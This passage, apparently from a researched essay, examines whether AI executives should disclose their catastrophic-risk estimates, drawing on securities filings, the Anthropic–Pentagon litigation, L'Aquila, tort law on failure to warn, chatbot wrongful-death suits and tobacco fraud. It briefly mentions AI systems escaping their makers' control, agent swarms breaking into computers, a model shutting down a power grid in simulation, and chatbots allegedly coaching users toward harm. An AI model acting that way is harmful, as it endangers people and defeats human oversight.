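The evidence that the warnings are a strategy is mostly about timing. Kayser-Bril doesn't claim to have found a plan, and thinks executives more likely noticed that the story worked. But ChatGPT came out in November 2022, which would explain why executives, journalists and politicians all began talking about AI risk a few months later. Altman had written about the danger in 2015, before OpenAI existed or had any regulation to avoid. The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 placed extra duties on the most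 powerful general-purpose models because of their systemic risks, which would be surprising if the warnings were meant to prevent regulation. However, Time reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the Act while Altman was publicly calling for regulation.

The suspicion grew in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk was again drawing attention away from present dangers, such as the military use of AI. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, blamed calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex." In the same story, carried by ABC News as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), Anthropic said it had called for regulation for years, and OpenAI pointed to its recent pause in training. The pause is the better answer,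 although looking cautious might also help a company sell shares.

An executive can respond to the objection that his warnings are marketing by changing how he warns people. He can publish the risk evidence, support rules that would hurt his own company, and discuss present harms in the same speech. If he says nothing, the public is left with the company's advertisements. The objection is strongest against an executive who can offer only a bare risk estimate and is about to sell stock. Such an executive might do better to let outside experts speak first, as long as he answers honestly when asked.

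### Lawsuits

Anthropic told investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation" (quoted in Chakravorti 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). The fear is realistic, because American courts generally let plaintiffs use an opponent's own statements as evidence. If an Anthropic model caused a disaster, the victims' lawyers would surely quote Amodei's estimate to show that he foresaw it. Foresight would be harder to prove against a competitor that had never given an estimate, so the more candid company could end up paying more in damages for the same conduct.

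However, the people who would bring such a lawsuit are the people the company endangered. The possibility that a warning might help them win damages is a poor excuse for withholding it. The excuse is weakest for the worst outcomes, because nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit after extinction.

Silence may not protect the company either, because litigation can expose private emails, and an executive who was alarmed in private but quiet in public will look as though he was hiding something. A commentary on the website The State of AI described Anthropic's choice before the filing as one between a frank account of the danger, which would help plaintiffs, short sellers and hostile senators, and a mild one, which would conflict with what the company's head of alignment science had said publicly and could be worse.

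Legislators could also reduce the legal risk of speaking candidly. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff can't use repairs made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent. One purpose of the rule is to stop fear of liability from discouraging repairs. Congress could protect good-faith warnings about AI in a similar way.

The risk section of Anthropic's prospectus runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to a chart in Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. But Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that existential risk appears only briefly and in the passive voice, and that the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot." Nolan noted that Anthropic did acknowledge such concerns "within our organization." Either fear of lawsuits or the wish to sell shares could explain the muted wording.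 Legal caution can justify careful phrasing, and even leaving a probability out of a particular document, but not telling investors that the danger is smaller than the executives believe.

### Government retaliation

Anthropic told investors that its positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action," according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026). The risks it listed included investigations, selective enforcement, unfavorable treatment in government purchasing, and visa decisions that could affect its employees, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report that relays Politico. The visa risk is a problem for the view that executives should simply accept the consequences of speaking out, because it falls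 on employees who didn't choose to speak out.

The company had recent experience of this. Its dispute with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began over permitted uses of its models. In fall 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On February 26, 2026, Amodei publicly refused the demand. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and in early March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic feared the measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year.

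Each statute led to a separate case, and the two courts disagreed. In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The restrictions had been in force for two years, during which the department had given the company a Top Secret clearance. Hegseth first threatened the designation after the dispute became public, and a department memo cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for distrust. The file the government assembled to justify its actions included Amodei's January essay.

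On September 25 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation made under the other statute by two votes to one. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. He also noted that restrictions built into Claude had stopped it from performing tasks for government users. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

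*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) observed that the government needed to win only one of the cases to leave contractors who use Claude in government work at legal risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing and argued that the judges had ignored "straightforward evidence" of retaliation, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018.

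The courts disagreed about whether a quiet refusal would have led to the same punishment. If Katsas is right, silence wouldn't have protected Anthropic, whereas Lin's view implies that the company was punished for speaking out. Lin's account of the motive looks stronger, because Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 employees of AI companies said the government's actions discouraged professional debate about the technology, including its potential for catastrophic misuse.

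But that speech criticized a customer for how it would use the product, so the case is only indirect evidence that an executive will suffer for saying AI might kill everyone. The fear still has some basis, because Trump has dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China, according to ABC News.

People usually excuse a witness who stays silent under threat, but the excuse gets weaker as the witness gets more powerful. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count, and can absorb a punishment that would ruin an employee. Amodei has also kept publishing since the designation, so he evidently considers the consequences bearable. For a smaller company, the threat could justify sharing an estimate of the risk privately with legislators instead of in public speeches, but not denying the danger to please the government.

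### Panic and the L'Aquila earthquake

People cite fear of panic, unlike the other reasons, to justify reassuring the public as well as staying silent. If the head of an AI company announced a one-in-five chance of catastrophe, people might empty shops and bank accounts, attack researchers, or give up on their futures.

Research on disasters gives little support to the fear that disclosure would cause panic. The sociologist Lee Clarke, reviewing five decades of studies in 2002, reported that people in floods, earthquakes and fires rarely lose control and often help one another. A more common problem is that people wait for somebody to confirm a warning. Bank runs are an exception, because it makes sense for each depositor to withdraw money if others are doing so, and a frightening announcement could set off a similar run on AI shares. Disaster studies also deal mostly with immediate, local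 dangers, unlike the danger from AI. But Amodei's estimate has been public since 2023, and no panic has followed.

Vague reassurance can reduce trust without persuading people. Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) tested different descriptions of a Covid-19 vaccine on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Openness about the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague, reassuring descriptions didn't make people more willing, and they lowered trust and strengthened belief in conspiracy theories.

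In 2009, Italian officials tried to calm the public in L'Aquila, a city in central Italy, where small tremors had continued for months and a local technician was predicting a large earthquake from radon measurements. The national Civil Protection Department called a meeting of scientists in the city for March 31. In a phone call that police recorded, the head of the department told a local official that the meeting was a media operation to reassure people. A court acquitted him in a separate trial. Shortly before the meeting, his deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television interviewer that scientists saw no danger because the tremors were releasing energy, and he agreed that residents could relax with a glass of wine. Seismologists don't accept that small tremors make a large earthquake less likely. At the meeting, the seismologist Enzo Boschi said that a major earthquake was unlikely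 but that nobody could rule it out.

The earthquake came six days later, on April 6, and killed 309 people. Many residents usually left their homes after a tremor and spent the night outdoors. Relatives of some of the dead testified that their families had stayed inside that night because of what officials had told them.

In October 2012 a judge convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each of them to six years in prison. The prosecutor had charged them with assessing the risk carelessly and giving the public false comfort. He accepted that nobody can predict an earthquake, although many headlines said that Italy had convicted the scientists for failing to do so. In November 2014 an appeals court acquitted all six scientists, finding that their assessment was consistent with the science of the time and that they weren't responsible for what De Bernardinis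 had told the public. The court upheld his conviction because he had told people they were safe, but cut his sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later.

The courts ultimately punished reassurance but not silence. The scientists faced no legal penalty for failing to correct De Bernardinis publicly, though that failure is harder to excuse morally. These rulings don't bind American courts. The prosecution could also point to particular people who changed their plans on a particular night, which would seldom be possible with a remark about AI.

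The L'Aquila earthquake case shows why reassurance can be worse than silence. Residents already had a precaution that worked, which was to go outside. If the officials had said nothing, more residents would probably have done so. Legislators drafting AI safety rules are in a similar position. They can carry on if an executive declines to comment, but they may stop if the executive tells them the danger is small.

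### Could anything excuse a misleading statement?

Misleading people is easiest to justify when even "no comment" would give the secret away. Stafford Cripps, Britain's finance minister, repeatedly denied that he would devalue the pound, then devalued it by about 30% in September 1949. If he had admitted he was considering it or refused to answer, traders would have sold pounds at once and brought on the crisis he was trying to manage.

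An AI executive could face something similar for a few days. Suppose the company has found a flaw that lets outsiders steal its most dangerous model, and a reporter asks about it before engineers have fixed it. If the executive refused to answer, thieves might infer where to look. An evasive or even misleading reply could be defensible if the executive told the authorities the truth immediately and corrected the public record once the flaw was fixed.

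That excuse applies only to details, and only for a short time. It doesn't apply to an executive's estimate of the risk, because he may hold that estimate for years and engineers can't quickly fix the underlying risk. Fear of lawsuits, retaliation or bad publicity doesn't excuse him either, because he can avoid most of what he fears by declining to give a number. If he always declines, whatever his current estimate, nobody can infer that estimate from a refusal.

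## Failure to warn in tort law

In the United States, people can sue a company for damages if its failure to warn them about a dangerous product led to their injury. The claim belongs to tort law, which covers negligence and other wrongs that injure people. Of the legal duties that might apply to an AI executive, the duty to warn most resembles the moral duty to tell people about a danger one has created. But courts developed it for products like power tools and medicines, which mainly endanger their users, and it poorly fits a danger to everyone.

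### What the plaintiff must prove

A model jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025), breaks the claim into elements. The plaintiff must prove that:

1. The defendant made or sold the product.
2. The product carried a risk that the defendant knew about, or could have known about from generally accepted science.
3. The risk was a substantial danger when people used or misused the product in a foreseeable way.
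4. Ordinary consumers wouldn't have recognized the risk.
5. The defendant didn't warn of it adequately.
6. The plaintiff suffered harm.
7. The lack of a warning was a substantial factor in causing that harm.

A plaintiff can bring a failure-to-warn claim under strict liability, in which case the company can't defend itself by showing that its silence was reasonable. The plaintiff can also claim negligence, but must then show that a careful company would have given the warning.

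Many states borrow their rules from the Restatements, summaries of American law written by an association of judges, lawyers and professors. Section 402A of the second Restatement of Torts, from 1965, made sellers strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous products. Under its comment j, a seller may have to give a warning to keep a product from being unreasonably dangerous, and one who does "may reasonably assume that it will be read and heeded" (quoted in Plaintiff Magazine's *A warning about your failure-to-warn case*). The 1998 Restatement on products liability replaced this with a separate definition in section 2(c). Under that definition, a product is defective if reasonable warnings could have reduced its foreseeable risks and leaving out those warnings makes it "not reasonably safe" (quoted in Jotwell).

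None of these rules depends on how probable an executive privately believes disaster to be. Two executives with the same test results owe the same warning, even if only one of them thinks disaster is likely.

### Risks that have never materialized

California holds a manufacturer to the knowledge of an expert in its field, so an AI company couldn't plead ignorance of published research. But the duty to warn covers only risks supported by generally accepted science. According to the notes to the jury instruction, a risk can be widely recognized and still be a minority view, which isn't enough. A plaintiff could point to the many researchers who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, and the company could point to prominent scientists such as Yann LeCun who have dismissed that risk. The company would also cite a California Supreme Court ruling that drug makers needn't warn of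 risks that are "merely speculative or conjectural." This argument would be weaker for smaller catastrophes. For example, after the attack on Hugging Face, a company could hardly dismiss as conjecture the risk that a swarm of agents might break into someone's computers.

Tort law also imposes no duty to warn of known or obvious dangers. Altman, Amodei and others have spoken about the risks of AI so often that a company might argue the public already knew. That is a reasonable answer to a complaint that nobody said AI could be dangerous, but not to a complaint that the company hid a particular test result, because a person can know that AI is risky in general without knowing how a specific model behaved. Failure-to-warn law therefore gives companies more reason to disclose evidence of risk than to disclose their executives' estimates of how likely a catastrophe is.

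### Is a model a product?

Strict liability applies only to products. The 1998 Restatement defines these mainly as tangible goods, though it lets courts include other things distributed and used in similar ways. Courts have generally excluded ideas. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had relied on a mushroom encyclopedia and eaten poisonous mushrooms.

The best-known ruling on AI came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself in February 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling, and it doesn't bind other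 judges. In the European Union, a directive that member states must adopt by December 9, 2026, expressly counts software as a product.

Failure-to-warn claims are harder to apply to models that companies don't release, like Anthropic's Model 2. If such a model caused a disaster, there would be no sale at which the company should have given a warning, so victims would probably have to claim ordinary negligence.

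### Tarasoff and the identifiable victim

Most of the people killed in an AI catastrophe might never have used the model that caused it. California has let bystanders sue over defective products since 1969, partly because they have no chance to inspect the product. It is less clear whether a company must also warn bystanders.

The most famous American case on warning strangers is the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). A patient, Prosenjit Poddar, told a psychologist at a Berkeley university hospital that he was going to kill a young woman when she came back from Brazil. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her in October 1969.

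People generally have no legal duty to warn others about what a third person may do. The court made an exception because of the relationship between therapist and patient. It held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may mean warning that person. Professional societies objected that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The court answered that unnecessary warnings were "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives they might save. It added that, according to the complaint, these therapists had predicted the killing.

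*Tarasoff* comes unusually close to basing a legal duty on what someone believes. An executive who has concluded that an AI system will probably kill people seems to be in a similar position to a therapist who has concluded that a patient will.

Four years later the same court limited the duty in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980). A juvenile offender had said that if the county released him he would kill a young child in his neighborhood, without saying which one. The county sent him home on leave and warned no one, and within 24 hours he murdered a neighbor's son. The court held that the county had no duty to warn about "nonspecific threats of harm directed at nonspecific victims." The victim had to be "readily identifiable." The court also doubted that public warnings about every such release would help much, because there would be so many. A later California statute requires a "reasonably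 identifiable victim," and the judges in *Barry v. Turek* disagreed about whether a member of a group could qualify.

*Tarasoff* probably wouldn't require an executive who fears for eight billion people to warn them, because the executive has no particular victim in mind. This result is strange because the duty to warn would cover a threat to one person but not a threat to everyone.

A better basis for a claim is an older rule, restated in *Thompson*, that people who create a foreseeable danger must warn those who are exposed to it and can't easily discover it. This rule fits a developer better than a therapist because the developer builds the dangerous system, rather than only learning about a danger. However, the older case behind the rule concerned a violent youth whom the state had placed in one woman's home, and the *Thompson* court refused to extend the duty to warn to a whole neighborhood.

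A company may not have to warn everyone directly. In a decision described by the American Law Institute, the Utah Supreme Court held that a manufacturer can sometimes warn users through an intermediary, depending on factors such as how serious the risk is and how likely the intermediary is to pass the warning on. Drug makers, for example, warn doctors. An AI company could similarly argue that it met its duty by warning a regulator with the power to delay a release.

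### Lawsuits over chatbots

AI injury suits so far concern harm to particular people, mostly users. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, killed himself. They claimed wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

Other plaintiffs are bystanders or their families. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* describes suits by the widow of a man killed in a mass shooting at Florida State University and by a man who says ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that in April 2026 a woman who said her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her won a temporary order keeping his account locked.

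Two lawsuits could show whether AI companies owe bystanders the same care as users. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had been confiding his delusions to ChatGPT, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate is suing in state court. His estate is suing in federal court, where the claims include failure to warn. On April 13, 2026, a federal judge refused to pause his estate's case while hers went ahead, according to the Daily Journal (2026).

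The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died in April 2026, make an argument close to *Tarasoff*, in a case where the person in danger was easy to identify. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports their claims that, 23 days before he died, their son asked ChatGPT about ending his life, and that OpenAI never alerted them.

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). More families sued in October. Eight states have also filed suits, according to a Reuters report cited in Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026). Press coverage up to early November describes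 allegations and procedural rulings but no verdicts against OpenAI.

### What is a warning worth?

Judge Learned Hand proposed a test for negligence in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor. Under this test, failing to take a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L).

Suppose an AI company knows that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident that would kill 1,000 people. The expected loss is one life, and US government agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million. Publishing a warning might cost a few thousand dollars, so failing to warn looks plainly negligent.

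That comparison assumes the warning would prevent the accident, when it might only make it slightly less likely. If it reduced the risk by one hundredth, it would be worth $130,000, still far more than it cost. If nobody could act on it, it would be worth nothing, and Hand's test wouldn't require it, however little it cost. Warnings can also do harm that doesn't appear in a company's accounts. The H2O law casebook *Products Liability* points out that warnings cost so little that omitting one often seems negligent, but that too many can confuse people or make them stop paying attention.

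A warning about an AI model is most useful to people who can act on it, such as hospital managers who could keep the model off their network.

Section 10 of the 1998 Restatement, on warnings after a sale, makes this an explicit condition. A seller must warn if a reasonable person in its position would, which depends on whether:

- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk.
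- It can identify people to warn, and can reasonably assume they don't know of the risk.
- It can reach them effectively, and they can act on the warning.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

In *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire applied this test to a golf car. Roderick Jenks was seriously injured when he fell off the back of one at a racetrack. The manufacturer, Textron, had put its warning on the dashboard, where someone riding on the back wouldn't see it. Three years before the accident, a lawyer for the family of a man who had died in a similar fall had asked Textron to put a warning on the back. One of the company's lawyers asked for details but apparently didn't pass the information on. The judge let Jenks present his case for a continuing duty to warn.

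An AI company can email its customers, so warning them after a sale is easier than it was for Textron. It can also withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, so a court might ask why it only sent a warning. When customers can't avoid a danger, the hardest requirement to meet is that they be able to act on the warning.

### Would anyone have acted differently?

Even if a company should have given a warning, the plaintiff must show that the lack of one caused the harm. OpenAI disputes causation in the Raine case. It says the chatbot told Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had been having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

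Courts in many states presume that people would have heeded an adequate warning, so the company must prove otherwise. Geistfeld argues in *Inadequate Product Warnings and Causation* that without this presumption, sellers would have too little reason to warn about risks they can't remove. The presumption makes sense for a patient who might have refused a drug, but it would be hard to justify presuming that a warning about AI risk would have led Congress to pass a law or stopped a rival company from building the same system.

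James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, who drafted the 1998 Restatement, later proposed that plaintiffs should have to specify what the company should have communicated, how, and to whom. That would be a good test for claims about catastrophic AI risk. A plaintiff would need to identify something the company withheld, such as a failed safety test, and somebody who would have used that information to prevent the disaster. It wouldn't be enough to say that the company should have admitted AI might kill everyone, since several chief executives signed the extinction statement.

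### Warnings don't excuse dangerous designs

Under comment j, a product that is safe when people follow its warning isn't defective. The 1998 Restatement gives companies less protection because it treats a warning as only one factor in deciding whether a product is defective, as FindLaw's *New Warnings About Product Liability* explains. In a 1998 Texas case, a mechanic ignored a prominent label and mounted a tire on a rim of the wrong size. The tire exploded and injured him. The Texas Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the manufacturer because a safer design was available.

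An AI company would have an even weaker excuse. The mechanic could have avoided the explosion by following the label, but no label would help a bystander avoid a system that has escaped its makers' control. Disclosing a danger might defeat a failure-to-warn claim, but victims could still sue over the design or the decision to build the system at all.

### How an executive's belief becomes evidence

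A plaintiff in a negligence case must show that a reasonable person would have foreseen the harm. They don't have to prove that the executive foresaw it, though the executive's public warnings would help their case. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that when companies acknowledge catastrophic risks and commit to safety standards, they strengthen the argument that reasonable care requires meeting those standards.

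A general estimate of risk may be weaker evidence against executives than they fear. Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25% covers many possible disasters, so it wouldn't show that he foresaw a particular model shutting down a particular power grid. A dated report of the model doing so in a simulation would be much stronger evidence. Similarly, the letter to Textron mattered because it described the kind of accident that later injured Jenks.

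An executive's state of mind matters more for punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. California allows them for malice, which includes despicable conduct in willful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. The plaintiff must prove malice by clear and convincing evidence, and a company generally pays only if a senior person committed or approved the misconduct. In 1981 a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages against Ford over a Pinto that caught fire when another car hit it from behind. Ford's managers knew of the danger from crash tests but decided against inexpensive fixes.

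An AI executive who said that catastrophe was likely and took no precautions would be in a similar position. One who published his concerns, paid for safeguards and delayed risky releases could use that record to show that he took other people's safety seriously. Candor therefore has some legal advantages as well as disadvantages. As *Tarasoff* notes, California doesn't allow punitive damages in a wrongful death action, though the victim's estate can sometimes recover them separately.

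Executives can be personally liable for a company's tort only if they committed it, directed it or took part in it. In 1986 the California Supreme Court let a woman sue the board members of her condominium association over an attack in her home. The board members had known about crime in the complex and had ordered her to disconnect outdoor lights she had installed for protection.

Several of the chatbot suits name Altman as a defendant, including one by Adams's estate, reported by Courthouse News, and one by the parents of a woman with epilepsy, described in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The Adams complaint alleges that he overrode safety objections to rush a model to market. If the estate proves that, it has a good argument that he took part in the tort. It would be much harder to hold him liable merely for failing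 to tell the public what he believed about extinction.

### Liability for a catastrophe

Tort law works badly when the damage exceeds what the defendant can pay. At $13 million a life, Anthropic's $131 billion would cover about 10,000 deaths. A disaster that killed a million people would cost the company no more than one that killed 10,000, so the threat of damages gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger one. Insurance might not cover the rest. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A catastrophe might also leave few people able to bring wrongful death claims, which generally belong to surviving relatives.

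In his 2024 paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been far worse, because courts can't collect damages after the worst disasters. Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that would do $1 trillion of damage beyond what the company could pay. The expected unpaid loss is $100 million. If there is also a 1 in 100 chance of a smaller accident of the same kind, punitive damages of $100 million ÷ 0.01 = $10 billion after such an accident would make the company bear the full expected loss in advance. Weil would award these damages without proof of malice, make developers strictly liable, and require them to carry insurance.

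The Constitution may be the biggest obstacle to such a large punitive award. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the smaller accident did $50 million of damage, the award in this example would be 200 times the compensation. In 2007 the Court added that juries can't use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people who aren't part of the case. Most of the people an AI company endangers wouldn't be part of the case.

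Courts would also need the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody knows how to measure. Taking it from executives' public statements would reward executives who gave low numbers or none, so courts would do better to rely on outside experts. The scheme also works only if small accidents and catastrophes have the same causes. Otherwise a company could avoid punitive damages by preventing small accidents without reducing the risk of a catastrophe.

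Kierans and colleagues rely more on existing negligence law. They cite a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat's owner for not having a working radio receiver, although many tugboats lacked one. By the same logic, an AI company couldn't defend poor safety practices by showing that its competitors were just as careless. They think courts could use the voluntary risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, as a measure of reasonable care. The agency's guidance for generative AI suggests a plan to halt development of an unacceptably dangerous system. At one point they argue that a company without such a plan would be liable for any resulting damage. That claim is too strong, because voluntary standards are only evidence of what reasonable care requires, and a victim would still have to prove that a plan would have prevented the harm.

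They also suggest limiting the liability of companies that obtain a federal safety certificate, modeled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps liability for nuclear accidents. That cap is now about $16 billion, enough to cover roughly 1,200 deaths at $13 million each. A similar cap for AI would leave most victims of a catastrophe uncompensated and give companies less reason to fear one. In return, the government could require companies, before any accident happens, to document their safety tests and the dangerous capabilities they discover, which no lawsuit for failure to warn can do.

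## Fraud by public denial in the tobacco and Exxon cases

A company that fails to warn people of a danger may be liable for negligence. If it knows of the danger and tells people there isn't one, it may have committed fraud. The US government proved this kind of fraud against the cigarette industry, and states and cities have since tried to prove it against Exxon and other oil companies, with mixed results.

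### Why the law treats denial differently from silence

In a traditional fraud suit, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant made a false statement of fact and that the fact was material, meaning that it would matter to a reasonable person's decision. The plaintiff must also prove scienter, a guilty state of mind such as knowing that the statement was false or not caring whether it was true. The plaintiff must then show that the defendant intended people to rely on the statement, and that the plaintiff did rely on it and suffered a loss.

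The federal mail and wire fraud statutes are broader. Prosecutors must show that the defendant used the mail or electronic communications to further a scheme to cheat people out of money or property, but they don't have to show that anyone believed the lie or lost money.

Someone who stays silent usually hasn't made a false statement. Silence becomes fraud mainly when a person has a special duty to speak, as a trustee does to a beneficiary, or has already told a half-truth, a statement made misleading by what it leaves out. One reason to treat denial more harshly than silence is that denial can persuade people not to take precautions they otherwise would, as happened in L'Aquila. A ban on lying is also easy to obey, because anyone can decline to comment, whereas a general duty to disclose dangers would leave people unsure how much they had to say.

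### What the tobacco companies knew and said

In 1953 the presidents of five American cigarette companies met to plan a response to growing public fear about smoking, and hired a public relations firm. On January 4, 1954, the industry published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country. It claimed there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and called for more research. The industry held this position for more than 40 years, according to the D.C. Circuit's *USA v. Council for Tobacco Research, et al* (2009), the main appeal ruling in the government's case. Meanwhile, the companies' own scientists concluded that smoking caused disease.

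The ruling contains many examples of the difference between what people in the industry wrote privately and what it told the public:

| Subject | In private | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | Reynolds scientists described the presence of cancer-causing compounds in cigarettes as "now well established." | 28 years later, a Reynolds advertisement called the link between smoking and disease an "open controversy." |
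| Addiction | In 1963 Brown & Williamson's general counsel wrote that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug." | In 1997 Philip Morris's chief executive compared smoking to eating Gummi Bears. |
| Light cigarettes | A 1978 British American Tobacco memo explained that smokers who switch to a weaker brand inhale more to get the same nicotine. | Companies promoted light brands as less harmful. |
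| Secondhand smoke | Industry consultants said that a 1981 study linking it to lung cancer was correct. | The Tobacco Institute, a trade group, said the study contained a statistical error. |

The Tobacco Institute's head of public relations wrote to its president that critics could accuse the industry of making "false or misleading statements to promote the sale of cigarettes," and that the charge might succeed.

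### The racketeering case

The federal government sued in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), which Congress had passed in 1970 to fight organized crime. RICO forbids people and companies from running an "enterprise" through a pattern of crimes, and two crimes can be enough for a pattern. The government argued that nine cigarette makers and two trade groups formed an enterprise to defraud smokers. Under this theory, each mailing or broadcast that furthered the fraud was a separate crime, even if the message was true, so letters about paying for favorable research counted along with false press releases.

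The trial began in September 2004 and lasted nine months. On August 17, 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the government on both racketeering counts in her *Final Judgment and Remedial Order*. Her accompanying opinion was 1,742 pages long, according to California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*. She found that the companies had lied about disease, addiction, light cigarettes, secondhand smoke, their control of nicotine levels and their marketing to young people, and that they had suppressed research and documents. She rejected the allegation that they had deliberately kept safer cigarettes off the market.

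The government won very little money compared with what it had asked for. In 2005 the appeals court ruled that the government couldn't use this part of RICO to take the companies' past profits, because the law allows only orders that prevent future violations. The Justice Department then asked for $130 billion for a program to help people quit smoking, and later reduced its total demand to $14.5 billion. Kessler refused to order the program, but she ordered the companies to stop describing cigarettes as "light" or "low tar" and to correct their false claims publicly. They also had to keep their internal documents from US smoking litigation public for 15 years, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al* (2006).

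The government had also wanted the companies to publish all the information in their files about health risks. Kessler refused to order this. So even companies that had committed fraud for decades had no general duty to disclose what they knew.

Kessler's order did not apply to one company, Liggett, because she concluded that it was unlikely to commit more fraud. Unlike the other companies, Liggett had admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, put disclosures on its packs, and cooperated with the government.

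### Proving what executives knew

On appeal, the companies argued that Kessler had added together what different employees knew without showing that any one person intended to deceive. If a scientist knows a claim is false and a press officer who doesn't know this publishes it, perhaps nobody has lied. The appeals court shared some of this concern. It doubted that a company could have a "collective intent" to defraud, and looked instead at the officers and employees who had made, ordered or approved each statement.

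But the judges allowed the government to prove intent indirectly. If a company's research repeatedly finds that smoking is addictive, its staff accept the finding in memos, and the chief executive then publicly denies it, a court may infer that he knew the denial was false, even without proof that he received the memos. At the least, he recklessly disregarded the truth, which was enough to prove intent. The government sometimes had direct evidence. Joseph Cullman, Philip Morris's president, denied in a 1971 television interview that smoking harmed pregnant women or their babies, although his head of research had told him otherwise two years earlier.

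The companies also argued that their statements about secondhand smoke were honest opinions, because scientists didn't reach a consensus on it until 1986. The court replied that people can commit fraud by denying what they know, whether or not other scientists agree yet. By the same reasoning, an AI executive who lied about dangerous test results couldn't use disagreement among outside experts as a defense.

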